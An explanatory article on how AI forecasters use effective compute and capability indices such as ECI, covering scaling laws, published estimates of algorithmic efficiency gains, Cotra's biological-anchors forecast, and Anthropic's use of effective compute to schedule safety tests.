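# Effective compute and capability indices in AI forecasting

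## Why forecasters want a single measure of AI progress

Effective compute and capability indices are two ways of expressing progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a single quantity. Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A capability index combines a trained system's results on many tests into one score. Forecasters use such quantities to estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing the work of a company's software engineers. Several of the best-known forecasts since 2020 are based on effective compute.

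A quantitative forecast of this kind needs a variable that tracks progress, the rate at which it grows, and the level at which the forecaster assumes the milestone arrives. Dividing the remaining growth by the rate gives the time left. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this method to date the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The variable is coding uplift minus one, where uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, so no help counts as zero. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the variable. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,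 so the model gives May 2028.

The difficulty lies in choosing the three numbers. Based on a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. If present uplift is 1.04 and the other two numbers are unchanged, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's fuller model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. A good variable is therefore one that forecasters can measure today, that has grown regularly enough to extrapolate, and whose value at the milestone they can defend. Candidates that do well on one of these criteria tend to do badly on another.

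### Training compute and what it buys

The systems in these forecasts are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm measures its error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The total number of additions and multiplications this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the system's training compute. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By 2023, the largest training runs used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

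With numbers of this size, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and draw their graphs on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Growth by a constant factor each year is then a straight line, and gains that multiply together can be added as OOMs. A tenfold gain from cheaper chips is 1 OOM and a threefold gain from bigger budgets is about half an OOM, so together they make about 1.5 OOMs, or a factor of 30.

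Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the network using examples of good answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a program can check. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, depend heavily on post-training. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A total in FLOP adds all the stages together, although an operation in post-training may well have a different effect from one in pre-training. The total also leaves out the computation that a model uses when it runs.

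Forecasters took training compute seriously because its effects turned out to be regular. Researchers who trained language models of many sizes found that the loss, a measure of the error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as the model and its data grow. A widely used version, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022, is

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no amount of scaling removes. A and B are constants. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, ten times more parameters shrink the second term by a factor of about 2.2, and ten times more data shrink the third by about 1.9. Training compute rises roughly with the product of N and D, so a compute budget limits how far down the curve a developer can go. The regularity concerns prediction error, however, and the forecaster wants to know what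 a system can do.

Researchers measure that with benchmarks, standard sets of problems with scored answers. Scores generally rise with training compute too, but once the best systems come close to full marks, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates a good system from a better one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, report how quickly this had begun to happen. AI took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a collection of language tests. They also point out that equal gains in percentage points can mean very different things. Going from 89% to 94% correct removes fewer than half of the remaining errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all of them.

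### Inputs and outputs

Compute, spending and research effort are inputs to AI development. Benchmark scores, the length of tasks a model can complete, and revenue are outputs.

Inputs are useful to forecasters because many can be observed early. Companies set budgets and build data centres before they train anything in them, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, treats the construction of large data centres as an early signal of how fast development capacity is growing and where it may run into limits. Forecasters can also reason about how far inputs can grow, since spending on a single training run cannot outgrow the world economy and chip factories can make only so many chips. A forecast based on inputs can therefore predict slower growth when money or chips run short. It is harder to use such a forecast to predict when AI will reach a particular milestone, because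 nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to replace a software engineer, for example, and the forecaster has to argue for a figure.

Outputs are closer to the milestone than inputs are, and anyone with access to the systems can observe them. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Revenue is also an output. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. Todd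 adds that revenue pays for more compute, which is an input.

An output series doesn't show what causes its growth. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four capability metrics and found strong evidence in three of them, including ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, that progress had sped up relative to a straight line through the data since 2023. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have predicted too little progress, and nothing in that line would have indicated the coming change.

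METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, studied the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration, while one who tracked only the scores would have seen it but could not have told how long it might last.

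Effective compute was meant to avoid this choice. It is measured in units of compute, an input that forecasters can project from budgets and chips, and it counts better methods as if they were extra compute.

### How effective compute entered forecasting

Before 2020 most researchers reported progress in algorithms as record scores and ignored how much compute the records took. Hernandez and Brown instead held performance fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. Their baseline was AlexNet, whose ImageNet results in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks from scratch until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy (the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images) and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data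 and half as many operations in each pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of the original Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by their own 25-fold estimate of the efficiency gain over those years to get 7.5 million, or about 6.9 OOMs (5.5 from compute and 1.4 from efficiency). They called this growth in "effective compute", meaning the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities if researchers had enlarged the old models and their data and done "nothing more clever than that".

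The paper described the estimate as more speculative than its other results. The factor of 44 is also less certain than it looks, because AlexNet spent the last third of its training on the final 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. If its makers had stopped before then, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Epoch AI later fitted a statistical model to about a hundred vision systems and estimated a faster rate, a doubling every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The same work showed that estimates by the fixed-performance method can differ by around a factor of ten, depending on whether the target is easy or hard.

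Within months, the AlexNet result had become part of a forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. To estimate the training compute required, Cotra started with the human brain, at a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and allowed a transformative model ten times as much. From this she inferred that the model would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, and she used the parameter count to estimate the amount of training data. That amount also depended on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the system needs for each useful signal about its performance. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible,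 so her median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. She also gave some weight to other anchors, including the computation performed by evolution.

On the supply side, she multiplied three factors, which *Transformative AI and Compute* lays out. The number of FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after 6 OOMs. Spending on one training run can rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit somewhere between 1 and 5 OOMs. A single variable is useful here because chip prices, budgets and research can all be converted into the same unit, and the forecaster can compare the total with one threshold. The median date was 2053.

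A single measure is convenient, but an error in any factor carries into the total. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates. She had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimate was 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which she assumed would improve 1.3-fold a year and which the later estimate put at about threefold. She had started from the AlexNet study's rate and deliberately lowered it, and she said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. To cover the roughly 12 OOMs the model required, 3.6-fold annual growth takes 22 years and 10.7-fold takes 12.

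Later forecasters kept Cotra's variable. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute as software × physical compute, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and his median was 2043. In the same year Epoch AI released a model based on its Direct Approach, which multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did but gets the threshold from the scaling law above. It starts from the amount of text a human judge would have to read to tell a model's work reliably from an expert's. If the judge needs as much text as a scientific paper contains, the model can in effect write the paper, and the scaling law gives the compute at which this should happen. The simulation put the probability of transformative AI at 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050,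 with a median of 2029 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these figures as its authors' considered views. This forecast too took its rate of algorithmic progress from image classification, using 0.4 OOMs a year before an adjustment for the change of field.

The AI Futures Project also built its model on effective compute, but in August 2026 it changed the model's front page to show ECI by default. The group explained that effective compute needs some measure of capability anyway, and that it had become doubtful whether a single figure for training compute determines capability. The model links the two quantities by a fixed conversion, so the change at first affected only the display. In November, however, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used ECI in the forecast itself. It extrapolated the speed-up of AI research per ECI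 point and dated an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to July or December 2027. If an ECI point always corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute, forecasters lose nothing by replacing a quantity they must infer with one they can observe. The forecast dates depend on whether this is true, which is an empirical question.

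## What effective compute means

To find out whether an ECI point always corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute, a forecaster first needs an exact definition of effective compute. The definition compares today's way of training a model with a reference method, which is an older combination of algorithm and data. Suppose a developer trains a model by today's method, using training compute C. The model's effective compute, E, is the training compute that the reference method would need to reach the same capability. (In the scaling law above, the letter E stood for something else, the floor under the loss.)

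### The formula and the shifted curve

Let r(C) be the capability that the reference method reaches with training compute C, and t(C) the capability that today's method reaches with it. Effective compute is then the value of E for which

r(E) = t(C)

The efficiency gain, g, is the number of times more compute the reference method needs. So g = E / C, and therefore

E = g × C

This is true by definition for any single model. It is useful to a forecaster only if we also assume that g is the same for small and large training runs. A researcher can then measure g on small runs and apply it to large ones.

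Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute, where each training method appears as a rising line. When researchers find a better algorithm or filter their training data more carefully, every level of capability takes less compute, and the line moves left. The table shows such a shift with invented numbers. Both methods gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

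| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, reference method | Score, today's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 110 |
| 10²⁵ | 110 | 120 |
| 10²⁶ | 120 | 130 |

A model trained with today's method on 10²⁵ FLOP scores 120. The reference method scores 110 with the same compute and needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 120. The model's effective compute is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP, and the efficiency gain is 10. Today's method needs a tenth of the compute at every score, so the two lines on the graph are parallel. Epoch AI calls this an oversimplification because a new method may help large training runs more than small ones.

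To calculate E for a real model, a researcher has to know how the reference method performs at 10²⁶ FLOP. Usually nobody has trained a model with that method at that scale, because developers don't spend their largest budgets on methods they have abandoned. Epoch AI points out that data on existing models don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate part of the reference curve, and the extrapolation gets longer as AI moves further beyond the reference method.

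### Why effective compute depends on a measure of capability

The definition also requires a way to judge whether two models have "the same capability", and different tests can give different answers. Suppose developers have worked mostly on programming since the reference method was introduced. Their 10²⁵ FLOP model might match what the reference method would achieve with 10²⁷ FLOP on programming problems, but only with 3×10²⁵ FLOP on general knowledge questions. The efficiency gain is 100 by the first test and 3 by the second. Both figures are valid, so a researcher who wants a single value has to decide how much weight to give each test.

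Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) gives an example with two measures of language models. The logarithm of perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, has fallen fairly steadily over the years. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until around 2022, when researchers introduced FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of a language model's central calculations. It then rose dramatically. Someone tracking context length would report a sudden burst of algorithmic progress that someone tracking perplexity would not see.

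The value of E depends on which abilities the test covers, but not on the scale used to report the results. If two models tie on a test, they still tie after someone doubles all the scores or takes their logarithms, so E stays the same.

Once a researcher has chosen a metric and drawn the reference curve, E depends only on the model's score. Two models that score 120 in the table have the same effective compute, even if one cost a hundred times as much to train. Researchers therefore cannot measure a model's effective compute first and use it to find out how capable the model is. The AI Futures Project gave this as a reason for displaying ECI instead.

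Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them much better at practical work, and a researcher who relies on those benchmarks will then overestimate the efficiency gain. According to Epoch AI, this was one of Cotra's reasons for lowering her estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI guesses that the problem calls for only slightly more scepticism, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

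Even with a single metric, the researcher must choose a target level of performance. In image classification, as the previous section noted, an easy target and a hard one can give rates that differ by about a factor of ten. Researchers can avoid this choice, Ho writes, by fitting a statistical model based on scaling laws to all the data and reading a single rate from its parameters. In effect, this averages over the possible targets. The method needs a lot of data, which researchers seldom have, and it assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

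Ho also asks which direction the comparison should run. One can ask how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the best results of 2024, or how much less the 2024 algorithms need to match the best results of 2020. The two answers can differ, though people often treat them as the same quantity. Suppose the newer method in the table scored 105 with 10²⁴ FLOP and gained 15 points for each tenfold rise in compute, instead of 10. With 10²⁵ FLOP it would still score 120, for which the older method needs 10²⁶, so the first comparison again gives a tenfold gain. But to match the older method's score of 100 with 10²⁴ FLOP, the newer one would need about 4.6×10²³, a gain of only 2.2 times.

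Hernandez and Brown measured the efficiency gain at AlexNet's level of performance and then applied it to the systems of 2018, switching from one comparison to the other. This is valid only if the gain is the same at both levels of performance. They couldn't check that, because nobody had trained a large enough AlexNet. Ho knew of little reliable experimental evidence on how far apart the two quantities are.

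### Where the definition runs into trouble

For some capabilities, the equation r(E) = t(C) has no solution. AlexNet assigned photographs to categories, and no amount of extra compute would have enabled it to write an essay. A reference method can also reach a limit on a task it can perform. If the supply of text is fixed, making a language model larger shrinks only one of the terms in the scaling law, and the loss levels off well above the floor. If a newer method gets below that limit, the older one can't match it with any amount of compute, and the newer method's effective compute is infinite or undefined.

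A defender of the concept could answer by comparing the methods in stages. The 2020 method may be unable to match the 2026 method's performance, but a researcher can compare 2026 with 2023 and 2023 with 2020, each at a level both methods can reach. Multiplying the two gains then gives the total gain, but only if gains combine that way. National statisticians do something similar with price indices when the goods in the shops change.

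Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, has questioned multiplying gains from different years, using the example of a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying the gains gives a factor of 1,000, but if the farm began with equal amounts of each fruit, its total harvest has grown only tenfold. Improvements in AI are like these gains if they help only the models and tests of their own time. For instance, a small selection of excellent text may help a small model but be useless for a larger one that needs more text. Data aimed at one benchmark may likewise do nothing for the abilities that researchers care about three years later. A forecaster who multiplies such gains will overestimate past progress in AI, and probably near-term progress too.

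How much this matters depends on how many improvements stop helping as models grow. Several of the largest seem to have lasted. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, kept its advantage over earlier designs at larger scales, and so did the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out. But Nesov points to a comparison of older and newer transformer recipes on the same dataset, which he reads as a total gain of fivefold over six years. Published estimates are usually several-fold a year. The comparison left out one important design change and, because the dataset was fixed, every improvement in data. The lasting gains from network design may therefore be modest, but the comparison doesn't settle whether the rest of the measured progress lasts.

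When a new training paradigm arrives, the measured growth in effective compute can depend heavily on which method is the reference. Suppose that under a new paradigm, each doubling of compute raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A tenfold increase in compute is 3.3 doublings, so it would be worth about 10 OOMs of compute in today's method, but only 1 OOM if the new paradigm is the reference method. Any rise in capability is by definition a rise in effective compute, but someone using the new paradigm as the reference could report that effective compute barely grew during a period of enormous progress. This matters for forecasts such as Cotra's, which expressed its requirement as the FLOP that a developer would need with 2020 methods. If a forecaster compared that requirement with growth measured in the new paradigm's units, the forecast date would be far too late.

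The formula fails more clearly for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the capabilities of its "teacher", BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The formula would treat this as an efficiency gain of about 33-fold. If a developer could apply that gain to its largest training run, of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, its effective compute would exceed 3×10²⁶. It can't, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce higher ones. The gain also appears only because researchers normally count just the small model's compute. If they added BERT's own training, the total would be 103% of the original compute for slightly less capability. That total overstates the compute behind each small model when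 many share one teacher, but it is the fairer figure for a developer who has to train the teacher first. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably matters less for the most advanced models, though it sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

A defender of effective compute can avoid much of this by fixing the metric and the reference method in advance and using the measure only over short spans. Over a year or two, the reference method is recent enough that someone may have used it to train a model at nearly the required scale. Fewer improvements will have expired, and the results of Ho's two comparisons should be closer to each other. This doesn't fully solve the problem for long-range forecasts such as Cotra's, because the reference curve is almost entirely a guess over 12 orders of magnitude.

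### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic tried to use effective compute to schedule safety tests in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined levels of dangerous capability and promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the matching security measures were ready. Because a model improves while it trains and thorough tests take time, it could pass a level before the company noticed. Anthropic therefore committed to testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even mid-training. It also aimed to design the tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then gain at most a factor of four before the next test, which would still leave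 it below that level.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to estimate this by tracking measures of capability, such as the error in predicting a test set of text. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin and kept the fourfold trigger.

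By the following year the definition was close to the formula above. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement equal to that from training the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure it on a weighted mixture of datasets in areas such as coding and science, so the weights would have partly determined when a model was due for testing. The company called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no measure for fine-tuning and other later improvements, so six months' worth of them also triggered a full assessment.

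The same version used effective compute to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would multiply effective compute by 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to a threshold of 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 2, the threshold would be about 550.

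Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the fourfold trigger is absent from the version that took effect in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The threshold for accelerated research is now a doubling in the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" to which automation has plausibly made a substantial contribution. A footnote still uses effective compute to illustrate this doubling. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold.

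The change of measure has not removed the need for judgement. The confidence interval around METR's index-based estimate of Anthropic's speed-up included values above and below the doubling in the policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

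## Estimating efficiency gains from published models

To use the formula E = g × C, a forecaster needs an estimate of how fast the efficiency gain, g, is growing. Researchers outside the companies mostly estimate this from models that developers have already released. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its capability and its release date. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate a yearly rate from these data. A researcher can hold capability fixed and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute, or fit an equation that relates performance to both compute and date. Both methods are observational, so they rely on the combinations of compute and software that developers happened to choose.

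### Drawing lines at a fixed capability

The researcher first chooses a level of capability, in practice a threshold or a narrow band of scores, because few models score exactly the same. She finds the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than every earlier one that had. She ignores the rest. She plots the logarithm of the selected models' training compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that capability. She repeats this at other levels and takes the average or median of the slopes.

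Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using capability scores derived from 38 benchmarks with the approach that also underlies ECI. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Across ten overlapping bands, each 0.3 units wide, the median fall in required compute was about tenfold a year. Estimates for individual bands ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, and two adjacent bands, 0.9 to 1.2 and 1.2 to 1.5, gave 3 and 400. They considered the method unreliable and used it only as a check on their main results.

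Each line depends on a handful of models, sometimes released over only a few months, so the estimated gain can be misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. That is an implausible rate of software improvement, and the gap arose because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for its level of performance.

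*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method for its main evidence. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a line at each of a series of score thresholds five points apart. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, or a halving every 2.9 months. A mean weighted by how much Scher trusted each threshold gave almost 60-fold, or a halving every two months.

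The median is safer than the weighted mean, because a single threshold raises the mean substantially. At 45 points, the line implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. Without that threshold, Scher's other slopes and weights give a mean of about 25-fold instead of 57-fold. He also refitted each line with one record-holder missing at a time. At the 10-point threshold, where only three models set the line, the estimates ranged from 1.2 times to ten million times a year.

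This method is more sensitive to errors in the compute figures than an ordinary average would be. It selects the lowest compute at each level, so one underestimate can set the whole trend, while an overestimate usually drops out of the calculation. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, was more capable and took about 7.8×10²³ FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or roughly 45-fold at a yearly rate. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. This extra computation at run time offsets part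 of the reduction in training compute, and the method doesn't count it.

### Fitting an equation to performance, compute and date

The alternative uses all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let parameters and data become more useful as time passes:

L = E + A·N^(−α)·e^(−α′(Y−Y₀)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β′(Y−Y₀))

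L, N, D and E mean the same as in that law, so E is the lowest possible loss, not effective compute. Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The new constants α′ and β′ measure how fast better software shrinks each source of error when model size and dataset size are fixed.

Waiting t years multiplies the parameter term by e^(−α′t). A developer could get the same reduction by making the model e^(α′t/α) times larger, so the efficiency with which models use parameters grows at the rate α′/α. In the same way, data efficiency grows at β′/β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of the efficiency gain is the sum of the two:

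growth rate of g = α′/α + β′/β

Ho and his co-authors fitted this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published and new measurements of how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They tested around 90 variants of the equation on models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant omitted the floor E because the data couldn't determine its value. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three.

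This became the standard figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. The estimate is out of date as a description of current progress because the models end in 2023 and it covers only pre-training. It was also less certain than the published interval suggests. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at three times a year but widened the interval to 1.5–64.

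Efficiency gains are hard to estimate mainly because software and scale improved together. If nearly every later model is both larger and better designed, many ways of dividing the credit between size and design fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that extending their estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

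The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper tries to separate the two influences by estimating them in turn. It starts from a simpler equation:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability score (not compute, as before), F is its training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared only models of different sizes that a developer had trained by the same recipe, so that better software couldn't account for the differences. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models of each period, leaving out those they knew to be distilled, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach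 a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

In the same estimates, b rises by about 0.3 capability units a year, which is how much software adds if compute stays fixed. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so software accounts for a little over half. As a rough check, the researchers grouped models that had used nearly the same compute and tracked how the best scores in each group rose. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, although the groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

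The results for the three families show how much depends on k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain in capability at fixed compute (units a year) | Fall in compute at fixed capability (times a year, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the past improvement to compute and more to software, and it makes each unit of capability equivalent to a larger multiple of compute. Switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 raises the fixed-compute gain by about half but the efficiency gain fivefold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it.

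This asymmetry matters for the choice between effective compute and an index. An estimate that software adds 0.1 to 0.5 units a year is imprecise, but a forecaster can work with it. Effective compute requires converting that estimate into an annual multiple of compute, which could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

Other reasonable choices move the result too. The table below puts the main estimates side by side.

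| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain (times a year) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation with date, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from model families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from model families, models with the best software | 9 | 3–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from all models together | 2.7–3.5 | 1.1–6.5 |
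| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute and date fitted in one step | 20 | 7–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2–30,000 |

Using all the models to estimate k brings the answer back down to about three, but it does so by wrongly attributing some of the gains from better software to compute, because models with more compute also tend to be newer. Fitting compute and date in a single step on much the same data gives 20, because it divides the gains between them differently.

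### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of these estimates differ because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better software gives to the largest training runs. Forecasters need the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a small company or a criminal group could train a model as capable as today's best, and the frontier rate to estimate when a new milestone will be reached.

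There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress. Once a strong model exists, other developers can distil it. They also know that the capability is achievable, and may know roughly how the leader did it. But catch-up needn't always be faster. If extra compute brings less and less at the frontier, better software could be worth a large multiple of compute there. Lines at a fixed capability measure catch-up directly. The estimate from model families comes closer to measuring frontier progress, because it follows the most capable models and leaves out those its authors knew to be distilled. The first kind of estimate can therefore give 16 and the second 6 without contradiction.

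One critic of Scher's estimate thought that it didn't describe catch-up very well either. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods when training Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two of the models that start his lines. The next developer to match such a model will look very efficient by comparison. The critic argued that catching up with Grok or Llama is different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that a single average describes neither. The critic expected the results without the two models to look like those of earlier studies.

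When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed out that three thresholds whose lines include neither model gave 17 to 26 times a year. The critic accepted that this part of the objection was wrong, but noted that removing what was probably a single influential model had moved the mean a good deal.

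The critic's other objections still hold. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have seen the questions beforehand. They are also more likely to be reasoning models, which use more compute at run time, as the Qwen comparison showed. The critic therefore still thought the estimate too high, but agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected about 13-fold. For catch-up on benchmarks, an annual rate in the teens looks better supported than either 3 or 60.

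Post-training complicates all the estimates. The 2024 figure excludes it, and so misses much of what developers have worked on since. Later studies use benchmark scores, which include the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training, so they count the improvement without all the compute that produced it. Scher thought that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models he studied, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

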